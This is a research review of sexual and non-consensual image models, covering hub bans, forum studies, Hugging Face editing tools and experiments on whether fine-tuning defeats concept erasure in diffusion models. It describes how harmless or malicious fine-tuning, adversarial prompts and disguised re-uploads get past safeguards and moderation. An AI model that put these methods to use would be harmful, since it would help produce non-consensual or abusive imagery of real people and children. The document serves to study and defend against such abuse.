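Researchers often have to infer intent from indirect evidence. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) collected sexual LoRAs from Civitai by searching for sexual keywords and then keeping the models that had at least one NSFW picture in their gallery. It describes such a picture as a good proxy for the intent behind the training. That is probably true in combination with the keywords, but the picture alone would be a bad proxy, because so many NSFW pictures on Civitai came from models that weren't flagged as NSFW. Without the keywords, a LoRA of an ordinary anime character could qualify because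 of one explicit picture.

Use is the hardest to observe. Downloads are a poor substitute. One artist interviewed by Mink and colleagues said they might download 200 gigabytes from Civitai in a day and make no more than three pictures. Software projects are no easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that referred to models advertised for restricted uses, but judged only 15 to be designed for harmful services. Many of the others were general tools for generating images or training models, which people can use for almost anything.

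The distinction also applies to fine-tuning tests. A tester chooses a topic by selecting the training pictures and imitates a use by selecting the evaluation prompts. The words "benign" and "malicious" describe the intent of an imagined user. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on Pokémon and then checked it for nudity, they combined an innocent topic with an explicit use. Explicit pictures from models with no sexual label were routine on Civitai in 2023, so this combination is less artificial than it may look. However, many of those pictures probably came from checkpoints that already drew nudity freely, so the adapter had no safeguard left to weaken.

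## Forums and investigations: what circulates beyond the hubs' rules

Anyone could find tens of thousands of models of real people on Civitai by searching for a tag, until the site banned them in the spring of 2025. Some reappeared on Hugging Face under meaningless names, and others circulate through forums and private groups. The evidence about these models comes from journalists, a European watchdog and two academic studies of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Some of it also covers a newer way to make sexual images of a particular person without an adapter of that person.

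### Civitai's ban on real people

On 22 May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and picture of a real person. According to Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), the ban covers private individuals as well as celebrities, whether or not the pictures are sexual. It also covers fan art of a film character if the picture shows the actor who played the part.

Civitai's most immediate reason for removing content depicting real people was money. Its card processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content and, LA Weekly reported, decided to stop handling its payments from 23 May, which left users unable to buy the site's currency or start memberships. Civitai was negotiating with specialist payment companies and had to remove the real-person content that same week to continue the talks. Pressure from payment companies had already led to smaller restrictions in April, when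 Civitai stopped creators from earning money on real-person content and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure.

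Civitai also cited new laws, especially the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The Act makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and requires websites to remove it on request, though the removal requirement took effect only in May 2026. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't cover people who share the tools for making NCII. So the law probably influenced Civitai's decision less than the payment companies did.

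Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to a list that Wagner and Cetinic gave to the news site 404 Media. That is about 16,000 more than the number of adapters flagged as a person of interest in January. If people kept uploading celebrity models at December's rate of almost 2,400 a month, new uploads would explain more than half of the difference. The ban's broad definition of a real person may explain the rest.

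### Re-uploads to Hugging Face

Users began organising an archive before the deletions started. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, and the total was probably higher because people were still uploading.

The re-uploaded models have names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name doesn't find them. A separate website matches old Civitai pages to the new copies, using a model's name, its old Civitai link or its hash (a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents). Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models included all three, and 404 Media found the 5,000 by entering data from the list there.

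This is a serious problem for hub surveys that rely on names and descriptions. Wang and colleagues searched for restricted uses up to May 2026 and found only 621 models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face may have deleted many of the 5,000 by then, but a keyword search would have missed most of them anyway.

Hugging Face's rules on such models are less clear than Civitai's. Its content policy prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent, but in 2025 404 Media found nothing in it that expressly forbids a model of a real person. A model that can produce both portraits and pornography therefore falls into a grey area. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported on dozens of clearer cases, models whose file names showed they were meant for pornography. After Transformer sent Hugging Face the links, the company removed only some of them and did not ban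 the accounts that had uploaded the most.

The policy still prohibited non-consensual sexual content in July 2026. Civitai has changed more. It first built a separate safe-for-work site, Civitai Green, where it says users can pay by card again. In April 2026, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, it made its main site safe for work and moved all mature content to a second site. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page, describes the same split and adds that the mature site takes only cryptocurrency. The split does not by itself bring back models of real people, because the 2025 ban applies to pictures of every rating. Civitai has said it might readmit some if it finds a way to verify consent.

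### Two studies of 4chan

Medeiros and colleagues studied a long-running series of 4chan threads in which people make and share NCII, and six Reddit communities for AI-generated sexual content. They collected 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, from 9 June to 21 November 2025. They analysed only the text and did not look at the images.

Reddit and 4chan serve different people. On Reddit, the researchers concentrated on commercial "nudify" apps and found 3,683 posts and comments that mention one, two-thirds of them with a referral link. Customers of these apps pay and upload a photograph without ever handling a model. On 4chan, people prefer to run models themselves. They mention LoRAs most often, in 13,834 comments (4.9%), followed by checkpoints in 10,009. Another 1,869 comments mention datasets for training LoRAs.

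The 4chan threads usually open with links to the same written guides, in which the researchers found download links for 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities and none of men. This count covers one shared collection, so it doesn't show how many such adapters the community has. The guides also teach people to train their own. One commenter claimed to have followed the instructions to make a LoRA of every girl he knew, using their pictures instead of a celebrity's.

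Some comments show that Civitai's ban affected this community. In July 2025, one person wrote that since the ban, members had to make new celebrity LoRAs privately, and that LoRAs of two particular women were hard to find. Mentions of tools and other resources also rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that activity may have moved from Civitai to 4chan, but their data begin after the ban, so they cannot compare activity before and after it. It is also unclear why people would take two months to react.

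The researchers also found that 40 of the 71 named users who started posting their own images had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught others. They conclude that these teachers are a good target for intervention. That may be right, but the study doesn't report how many of the users who never posted images had also talked to a teacher. Without that comparison, the figure could just mean that active members talk to many people, including teachers.

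In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a different part of 4chan, a board where people request sexual images and others make them. They collected 80,366 posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026 and did analyse the pictures, using automatic classifiers. They identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual items (15,902 images and 8,203 videos).

| | Medeiros and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
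|---|---|---|
| Period | 165 days in 2025 | 41 days in 2026 |
| Material from 4chan | 282,154 comments | 80,366 posts |
| Analysed | Text | Text, images and videos |
| Real-person LoRAs found | 156 | 864 described as NSFW |
| Requests for images that someone fulfilled | 0.4% | 22.6% |

The last row suggests how much the results depend on the venue and the method. Medeiros and colleagues counted a request as fulfilled only if someone replied directly with a picture or a tool. Cui and colleagues studied a board dedicated to requests and used face recognition to look for the same person anywhere in the thread. They think their figure is still too low because the software misses unclear faces.

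### Who the pictures depict

Cui and colleagues' main finding is that 55.78% of the items depict people who are not celebrities. This is a share of images and videos, not of victims. The share of victims who are not celebrities is probably higher, since celebrities appear repeatedly, with the 50 most frequent accounting for 38% of the celebrity items.

The classifier that separated celebrities from other people classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. If its mistakes went equally in both directions, the true figure would be about 58%. But if every mistake was a minor celebrity it missed, the figure could be as low as 44%. So "about half" is a safer summary than "most".

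The pattern is stronger in the requests, where 75% of 16,876 were for people who aren't celebrities. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift from public figures to people in the users' own social circles. Some requesters clearly know the women, and some makers insist on being told who the woman is and how the requester knows her. But the non-celebrity category also includes strangers with fewer than 10,000 social media followers, so nobody knows how many targets are acquaintances.

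It is also hard to tell how much has changed over time. The paper compares its result with 4.7% in earlier research, but that research covered places where celebrities were the main or only permitted subject. A board without that rule might have had just as many ordinary people in 2023.

Adapters of real people published on the hubs are overwhelmingly of celebrities and internet personalities, and so are those shared on 4chan. Cui and colleagues found 864 LoRAs of specific people described as NSFW there, and 98.6% of them depict female celebrities. But about half of the pictures and three-quarters of the requests are of other people. Users probably make some of these pictures with adapters they train and keep private, and others without an adapter.

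### What surveys and forum studies miss

Most of the celebrity adapters on forums came from the hubs. Cui and colleagues found that 98.7% of the NSFW models shared on the board came through one archive site. Of the models on that site, 99.6% had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face, and the original host had deleted 63% at least once. A survey of the original hosts could have counted the deleted models only before they were deleted. Wang and colleagues' survey includes an archive site that lists models from other hubs, so it should recover some of them.

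Hub surveys miss adapters that nobody uploads to a hub, but people can still share these through private messages or temporary file hosts. Medeiros and colleagues quote an exchange in which a member recommends an experienced maker who distributes LoRAs only by torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers. Many of the guides in the study had disappeared by the time the researchers finished the paper.

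Forum studies are also incomplete. Long-standing members told others on 4chan that they keep their more extreme material for encrypted group chats, partly because they believe the law doesn't cover those chats. A public forum may therefore show the milder part of what its members make. Over 95% of the comments in one study and 91% of the posts in the other were anonymous, so the researchers could not count the people involved or follow most of them over time.

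Pictures also don't come with a record of how they were made. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess the base model behind fully generated images. They left out partly altered photographs because the detector often misclassifies these as real. It attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion and SDXL, and 15.3% to FLUX. A guess at the base model doesn't reveal whether the maker added a LoRA, which one, or how it was trained.

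The detector's video results are more lopsided. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Alibaba's Wan and 7.3% to Tencent's Hunyuan, both open-weight models. Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate content from the training data, but people have fine-tuned the model to produce such content.

### From twenty photographs to one

A real-person LoRA stores a likeness in its weights, so for each person the maker has to collect perhaps 20 photographs and train a separate file.

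An image-editing model gets the likeness from the user's photograph instead. It typically receives an encoded photograph y as well as the usual noisy latent z_t, noise level t and encoded prompt c:

ε_θ(z_t, t, c, y)

Its developers train it on many examples, each with a picture, an instruction and the edited result, so it learns to change what the instruction mentions and keep the rest. The face comes from y each time the model runs, so the weights θ don't need to contain anything about the person, and the same weights work for anybody.

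Fine-tuning can still play a part when an editing model can't draw nudity. Someone can train the model once to remove clothes from people in general, and every user can then apply the result to any photograph. Cui and colleagues describe fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion that work like this. Video models such as Wan can also animate a single photograph.

Several of Cui and colleagues' numbers fit this explanation. Videos, which usually start from one photograph, depict non-celebrities more often than images do (60% versus 53%). SDXL, the most common base for the LoRAs shared on the board, was used for 36.4% of the generated images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of non-celebrities. Celebrities have many published photographs and existing LoRAs, while a requester may have only one picture of a neighbour.

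The older method is still in use, since videos and undressed photographs make up 44% of the items. The other 56% are images that a model generated in full. Some of these may also have started from one photograph, but many probably relied on LoRAs. A LoRA has a practical advantage over a single photograph, which shows a person from only one angle and leaves the model to invent the rest.

### The investigation of Hugging Face's editing tools

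Hugging Face hosts models and Spaces, small web applications that run a model in the browser. A user needs no graphics card, software or technical knowledge. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, investigated Spaces in the summer of 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests.

In one test, testers gave nine models a picture of a woman and a plain six-word instruction to undress her. The models were those behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant on 25 June. The woman was AI-generated, so the test harmed nobody. Seven of the nine models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

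In a much larger test, researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% had code that checked the output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. The 3% figure often appears next to the seven out of nine, but it comes from a separate, broader sample that was not limited to editing tools. It also covers only filters in the Space's own code, so a Space would count as unmoderated even if its underlying model refused some requests or it sent them to an outside service with its own filter.

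The researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for, using branding that did not suggest sexual use. These Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classed 73% of them, about 790, as sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of these people were women. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable people. The researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real and how many were AI-generated.

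Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual content would attract more such requests. But their figure could also be too high for ordinary editing Spaces. Someone who got an error message might have reworded the request and tried again, and each version would count separately. People whose requests fail elsewhere may also try many unfamiliar Spaces, while someone who wants to remove a background can use almost any tool. The experiment is good evidence that this demand is common on Hugging Face, but not of its exact share.

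The findings drew a quick political response. On 30 July, a senator on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee asked Hugging Face what review it had carried out before an image-editing Space became public (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting platform and the media regulator, according to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026). The European Parliament had already voted in June to ban AI systems designed to create NCII and those without reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, but in July the Council of the EU still had to adopt it formally.

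In August, the project's web page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), added that the group had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. Such a test examines what an application does, so it would also flag an editing tool that contains no adapter of any real person.

Because of this change, a fine-tuning test that trains a model on one person's photographs reproduces only some of the abuse. If an editing model already undresses people on request, there is no safeguard for fine-tuning to remove. If it refuses, the relevant attack may be a single general fine-tune that other people download. Neither case requires training for each new victim.

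### Models of abused children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and gets it removed, and Thorn, an American child-protection nonprofit, have documented that offenders fine-tune open-weight models on existing abuse images. Some of these models are made to produce new images of one particular child whose abuse is already on record, and who may be an adult by then.

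These models differ greatly from a celebrity LoRA on a hub, even if the training method is the same, because the training pictures are themselves illegal, even to possess in many countries. The makers have strong reason to avoid public hubs, so a survey of tags or file headers is very unlikely to find their work. The watchdogs' evidence shows that the practice exists, but not how many such models there are or what training settings are typical.

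The forum and Hugging Face studies add some numbers, mostly on other forms of abuse. Medeiros and colleagues used keywords to flag 4,153 of the 4chan comments (1.5%) as referring to minors. Most of the flagged text was about adult public figures in underage scenarios or people close to the age of majority. The researchers reported the thread to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

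On AI Forensics' own Spaces, 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor, or about 53 requests in a week. The senders were trying to use a general editing tool with a photograph or written description, without an adapter trained on the child. In 2025, the National Center received more than 30,000 reports of people trying to generate CSAM from uploaded pictures or text prompts. Those reports cover many kinds of AI services, so they can't be used to estimate how often offenders fine-tune a model.

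## Controlled experiments: how researchers and developers simulate fine-tuning

An adapter on a hub comes with no record of how its training affected a model's safeguards, so researchers who want to know have to train their own adapters and test the model before and after. Most of these experiments test concept erasure, and several research groups have found that a model can start generating what its developer suppressed after someone trains it on harmless pictures of something else.

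### How erasure works

Retraining a large model without the unwanted pictures is expensive, so erasure methods edit the finished model. The best known is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion). Let ε₀(c) be the original network's noise estimate for a prompt c, and ε₀(∅) its estimate for an empty prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture. ESD trains the model so that its estimate for the erased concept becomes

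ε₀(∅) − η[ε₀(c) − ε₀(∅)]

where η sets the strength of the erasure. A prompt for nudity then pushes the picture away from nudity. Another method, SDD, trains the model to treat such a prompt like an empty one. UCE needs no training. It calculates new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers, so that the concept's words have the same effect there as an empty prompt and other words change as little as possible.

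All three methods change how the model responds to a prompt but leave much of the related knowledge in the weights. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "skin", a harmless concept the model keeps, which makes nudity easier to relearn.

In *Unstable Unlearning* (October 2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2.1, then trained the models on seemingly unrelated images. They found that erased concepts could return, and called this "concept resurgence".

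### The Pokémon experiments

Two months later, Kim and colleagues published the most detailed early measurements. They applied ESD and SDD to Stable Diffusion v1.4 to suppress nudity, then trained the protected models on one of three sets of anime-style pictures. The Pokémon set has 848 pictures and no humans, while the Naruto set has human characters. The third set has 1,000 Danbooru pictures, which the researchers checked for nudity, although some are mildly suggestive. A program, either BLIP or BLIP-2, captioned all three sets.

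Each run lasted 5,000 steps, with four pictures per step. The researchers then gave the models four sets of prompts, two openly sexual and two that were more ambiguous, and counted the resulting pictures in which the NudeNet detector found exposed body parts.

| Safeguard | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, full fine-tuning | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
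| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, full fine-tuning | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

In the LoRA rows, both the safeguard and the later training are LoRAs.

More nudity returns when the training pictures are closer to the erased concept. Pokémon training leaves most of the protection in place. The fully fine-tuned ESD model then shows nudity in 17.8% of pictures, compared with 47.0% for an unprotected model with the same training. Little protection remains after Danbooru training, where the figures are 40.0% and 52.5%.

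The results behind these averages differ by prompt. Kim and colleagues also used "clean" prompts, which describe people without asking for anything sexual. After Pokémon training, the four protected models showed nudity in 1% to 5% of the pictures from these prompts, up from 0% to 2%. NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts, so such small changes mean little. On the most explicit prompts, the smallest increase after the same training was from 24% to 34%, and the largest was from 9% to 40%. Pokémon training therefore mostly makes the models obey sexual requests again, and rarely adds nudity to an ordinary portrait. Danbooru training led to more nudity on clean prompts, at 6% to 19%.

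The paper also tests training a LoRA on a model whose developer has edited the whole model, which is closer to what happens on the hubs. In a separate measurement with ESD and Pokémon, the share of pictures classed as unsafe barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.9%, and detected nudity rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. When the safeguard was itself a LoRA, the unsafe share rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. One comparison isn't enough to show that LoRAs are safe on fully edited models, but it does mean the LoRA rows in the table are a poor guide to that case.

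The size of the training set and the length of the run matter too. Kim and colleagues varied the Pokémon set from 5 to 848 pictures. With small sets, nudity returned quickly, then declined as the model began to memorise its training pictures. With large sets it kept rising, in some SDD runs to about 70% of generated pictures. A test that measures only the end of a run on five pictures could therefore miss an earlier failure. The researchers chose 5,000 steps as their standard partly because that length showed the effect well on sets of about 1,000 pictures, so their results are better evidence that the problem exists than of its typical size.

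### Why harmless training undoes the safeguard

Nudity came back before the model had learned the anime style. Kim and colleagues argue that moving the weights back towards the original model is the quickest way for training to reduce its error, so training undoes the safeguard before the new pictures shape the weights.

They tested this with DreamBooth, using five pictures of sneakers to train one LoRA on the protected model and another on the original model. They then attached each LoRA to the original model and prompted it for explicit pictures. The LoRA from the protected model produced harmful images 62% of the time, and the LoRA from the original model did so 32% of the time. So the first LoRA had learned something close to the opposite of the safeguard, and this affected even a model that had no safeguard. Hub users often run adapters on a different checkpoint from the one the adapters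 were trained on, so this could also happen outside the lab.

The proposed remedy, Modular LoRA, follows from the same explanation. The developer stores the safeguard as a separate LoRA and detaches it while the user trains, so the training has nothing to undo. The developer reattaches it for generation:

W' = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_user

With this arrangement, the share of images with nudity after the three kinds of training averaged 6.1% for ESD and 1.8% for SDD. The arrangement worked less well on other harmful images, such as violent ones, whose share rose from 41.4% to an average of 48.7%.

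Modular LoRA suits a company that trains adapters for its customers on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model would have to publish the unprotected weights W₀ and trust users to attach the safety LoRA. Kim and colleagues accept this limit and call the method an intermediate solution.

They also report that DreamBooth training on photographs of a person's face could lead a protected model to produce nude pictures of that person. They withheld these results for ethical reasons, so there is no figure for how often it happened.

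Their tests on FLUX.1 [dev] are harder to interpret. They trained a rank-16 LoRA on the Pokémon set and asked for portraits "signed by the artist". The share with a signature rose from 3% to 25%, although none of the training pictures had one. Nudity also increased, but the paper shows only selected pictures and gives no percentage. Black Forest Labs had not published what training data it used or how much safety work it had done on the model, so the signatures show that fine-tuning can bring back something the model rarely drew, but not that it broke a deliberate safeguard.

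### Rehearsing the attack during training

Before releasing a model, a developer can simulate how others might later train it. Gao and colleagues' meta-unlearning simulates malicious fine-tuning. At each stage, the developer briefly trains a temporary copy of the model on harmful pictures and checks what the copy has learned. The developer then adjusts the weights it plans to release so that this training would work badly.

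Let g_harm and g_safe be the gradients of the training error on harmful pictures and on related harmless ones. A gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For a small training step τ, the method minimises approximately

−L_harm + τ‖g_harm‖² + τζ(g_harm · g_safe)

where L_harm is the error on harmful pictures and ζ is a weighting. The first term keeps the error high. The second makes the gradient small, so each step of harmful training achieves little. The third makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that a model that gets better at nudity gets worse at related harmless concepts such as "woman". Gao and colleagues describe the harmless knowledge as "self-destructing".

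They combined this with six versions of existing erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. For malicious training, they used images that FLUX.1 had generated from sexual prompts. For harmless training, they used generated images of a dog, a cat, a desk, a house and a tree. The table gives the percentage of nude images before training and after 300 steps for four of the six versions. RECE is a stronger variant of UCE.

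| Erasure method | Version | Before training | After harmful training | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (weak setting) | Standard | 6.3% | 34.5% | 14.8% |
| ESD (weak setting) | Meta-unlearned | 0.0% | 26.1% | 4.2% |
| SDD | Standard | 1.4% | 54.2% | 18.3% |
| SDD | Meta-unlearned | 0.0% | 48.6% | 7.8% |
| UCE | Standard | 16.9% | 36.6% | 26.8% |
| UCE | Meta-unlearned | 1.4% | 25.4% | 4.2% |
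| RECE | Standard | 4.9% | 22.5% | 7.7% |
| RECE | Meta-unlearned | 4.2% | 13.4% | 5.6% |

Meta-unlearning works fairly well against harmless training, which it was not mainly designed for, but it mostly just delays the return of unlearned content under harmful training. After 300 steps, the meta-unlearned SDD model produced nearly as much nudity as the standard one. Every score is a multiple of about 0.7 percentage points, which fits a test of 142 pictures, so a two-point gap is only about three pictures. The larger gaps are much too big for a difference of a few pictures to matter.

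The self-destruction also seems partly temporary. In one model examined more closely, the prompt "woman" produced nothing human after a single step of harmful training, but within 12 steps it again produced recognisable images of women, though of poor quality. Someone willing to train for longer might repair the damage.

Pan, Gao and colleagues take a related approach in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*. Their approach is inspired by the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities as they learn new ones.

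### GIFT: damaging what the model would need to relearn

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, start from the problem that a model can draw something badly and still hold the information it needs to relearn it. Their method alternates between two kinds of training. In one, the model practises on safe pictures, which preserves its ordinary abilities. In the other, the program changes the cross-attention layers to increase the error on unwanted pictures and to make the network's internal signals for those pictures resemble random noise:

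L_immunise = −L_harm + βL_noise

L_noise measures how far the internal signals are from noise, and β sets its weight. Without this term, the output could get worse while the earlier layers stayed almost intact.

The researchers tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 26 objects, ten artistic styles and pornographic pictures. For each style they generated 40 pictures and used 20 for the defence and the other 20 for the simulated attack. They compared GIFT with ESD and with IMMA, an earlier defence that also tries to make a model hard to retrain.

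An ESD-protected model recovered Van Gogh's style within about 100 fine-tuning steps. With GIFT, the model produced no Van Gogh pictures until about step 600. After that it copied some of the training pictures but still couldn't generate a cat in his style. IMMA blocked the attack at least as well, but badly damaged the model's ability to learn harmless subjects.

For pornography, the main results are example images at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 fine-tuning steps. ESD failed quickly, while GIFT still gave noisy or failed images. GIFT's results look better than meta-unlearning's, but the two papers use different data, base models and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

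GIFT also had an advantage that a developer wouldn't have, because the pictures for the defence and the attack came from the same small collection, while real users choose their own. Abdalla and colleagues admit that representative examples of unsafe content may be hard to assemble, that they protected against only one concept at a time, and that a more sophisticated attack might succeed. They did show that a single GIFT defence resisted both a LoRA and DreamBooth, whereas IMMA needs a separate defence for each.

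### ResAlign and its successors

Meta-unlearning and GIFT mainly defend against people who want the erased content. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), like Kim and colleagues, focus more on people who fine-tune for other reasons. Their paper, *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, reports that leading erasure methods largely fail even when the model is later fine-tuned on entirely harmless data, and proposes a method called ResAlign.

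Like meta-unlearning, ResAlign takes future training into account, but it uses a mathematical shortcut. It treats the fine-tuned weights θ' as the ones that minimise

L(θ') + ‖θ' − θ‖² / 2γ

where θ are the released weights, L is the error on the user's pictures, and the second term reflects the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves the weights near their starting point. (The lowest value of this expression is known as a Moreau envelope.) The developer can then estimate how a change in θ would affect the model after fine-tuning, without tracing every training step. ResAlign repeats this for a variety of simulated training configurations, so that the protection doesn't depend on a single one.

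*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) later tested ResAlign against other methods and introduced SHACE, a method for choosing where in the model to make the erasure. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and some of them barely change when people fine-tune the model on ordinary subjects. When an erased model is fine-tuned, the output of these stable heads ends up closer to the original model's than the output of other heads does. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and makes the erasure in the rest of the network.

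In the main test, researchers erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then trained the model on four pictures of a dog. After DreamBooth training, the success rate of ordinary requests for a gun rose from 2% to 24% with ESD, from 4% to 8% with ResAlign, and from 0% to 6% with SHACE. With UCE, one of the oldest methods in the test, it rose from 8% to 10%. After LoRA training, ResAlign stayed at 4% and SHACE reached 2%. The scores move in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 prompts, so the two-point gap between ResAlign and SHACE would be a single picture.

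SHACE has a clearer lead when an attacker searches for unusual prompts that get past the erasure. After DreamBooth training, one such search succeeded 56% of the time against ResAlign and 16% against SHACE. However, ResAlign already failed 36% of the time before fine-tuning. Much of the gap is therefore due to how thoroughly the two methods erase guns initially.

Li, Xiong and colleagues also tested their explanation by protecting different heads. The success rate of ordinary requests rose to 34% after DreamBooth training when no heads were protected, but was only 4% when either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads were protected. Most of the benefit on ordinary prompts therefore seems to come from protecting some heads, whichever they are. Choosing the stable ones mainly helps against adversarial prompts.

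SHACE's developers don't claim that it stops deliberate relearning, which they describe as an unsolved problem for every method that erases a concept by changing weights. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) supports this view with an attack, DiMRA, that reverses leading erasure methods based on fine-tuning. The paper also proposes a defence, DiMUM, that is more robust against this attack.

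### Filtering children out of the training data

If erasure is fragile because the knowledge remains in the model, a developer could instead filter it out of the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach. Removing known CSAM from the training data isn't enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned from separate pictures. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

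The researchers used images of a child wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for CSAM, with the glasses representing the sexual content. They trained models of the Stable Diffusion 1.x design from scratch on two public datasets, with and without a filter that removed images of children, and had people judge the resulting pictures.

The filter was imperfect. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children in one dataset, but also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Creţu and colleagues estimate that their filter left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger one.

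They measured difficulty by the number of attempts Q that someone needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, Q is the smallest whole number for which

1 − (1 − r)^Q ≥ 0.95

With the filter, Q was 12 for the smaller dataset and 9 for the larger, or success rates of roughly 23% and 30% per picture. The researchers then trained a LoRA on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children. After that, the filtered model needed only one more attempt than an unfiltered one for the smaller dataset, and no more for the larger. When they personalised the models with DreamBooth on photographs of particular child actors, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models.

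These numbers slightly understate the filter's effect. Pictures from the filtered models counted as successes even though the children in them looked more than seven years older on average than those from unfiltered models. Many looked like teenagers. Fine-tuning reduced the age difference to about three years.

A perfect training-data filter would not have solved the problem either. To simulate one, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained. None of the prompts they tried produced it. After they trained a LoRA on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. They repeated the test with the letters of the name shuffled, because "gatito" means "small cat" in Spanish and might have helped the model. When they trained only the image network, the model could produce Sprigatito but didn't reliably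 add glasses. When they also trained the text encoder, 85 of 100 images showed Sprigatito with glasses. A test that leaves out text-encoder training can therefore underestimate what a user could achieve.

Sprigatito resembles a cat, and the model had seen many cats, so a concept with no close relatives might be harder to add. Children share most of their features with adults, so they are not such a concept. A more important limitation of the stand-in is that the models had seen many people wearing glasses, just as some real models have seen a lot of nudity. If a developer also removed sexual content, an attacker would have to restore both concepts, so filtering only one is a weaker defence.

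Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. "None" is about right for anyone who can train or download a LoRA, but a little too strong for someone who only writes prompts, because the filter affects an open-weight model in the same way as a closed one until somebody fine-tunes it.

### The experiments side by side

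The table lists the fine-tuning runs in these papers. A dash means the paper's main text gives no value. The number of configurations counts different combinations of data, method and training length, but not different safeguards.

| Experiment | Base model | Training pictures | Captions | Method and rank | Steps | Aim | Configurations | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, main test | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 848 Pokémon, about 1,000 Naruto or 1,000 Danbooru | BLIP or BLIP-2 | Full or LoRA, rank – | 5,000 | Harmless | 6 | Nudity detector |
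| Kim and colleagues, FLUX | FLUX.1 [dev] | Pokémon or Danbooru | BLIP or BLIP-2 | LoRA, rank 16 | 1,500–2,000 | Harmless | 4 | Signatures; example pictures |
| Gao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 (SDXL for example pictures) | Generated from 1 or 5 prompts, number – | – | – | 50–300 | Both | 12 for nudity | Nudity detector |
| Abdalla and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 20 per style; a few per object; part of a set of 40 for pornography | – | DreamBooth; LoRA in one test, rank – | Up to 2,500 | Malicious, with harmless controls | 37 targets | Similarity scores; example pictures |
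| Li, Xiong and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4, v1.5 and v2.0 | 4 of a dog; also a person or a vase | – | DreamBooth, LoRA and three others, rank – | 200–600 in one test | Harmless | 7 for guns | Success rate of prompts |
| Creţu and colleagues, child filter | Trained from scratch, Stable Diffusion 1.x design | 1,000 of children | Web captions | LoRA, rank 16 | 5,000 | Malicious, by proxy | 1 per dataset | Human raters |
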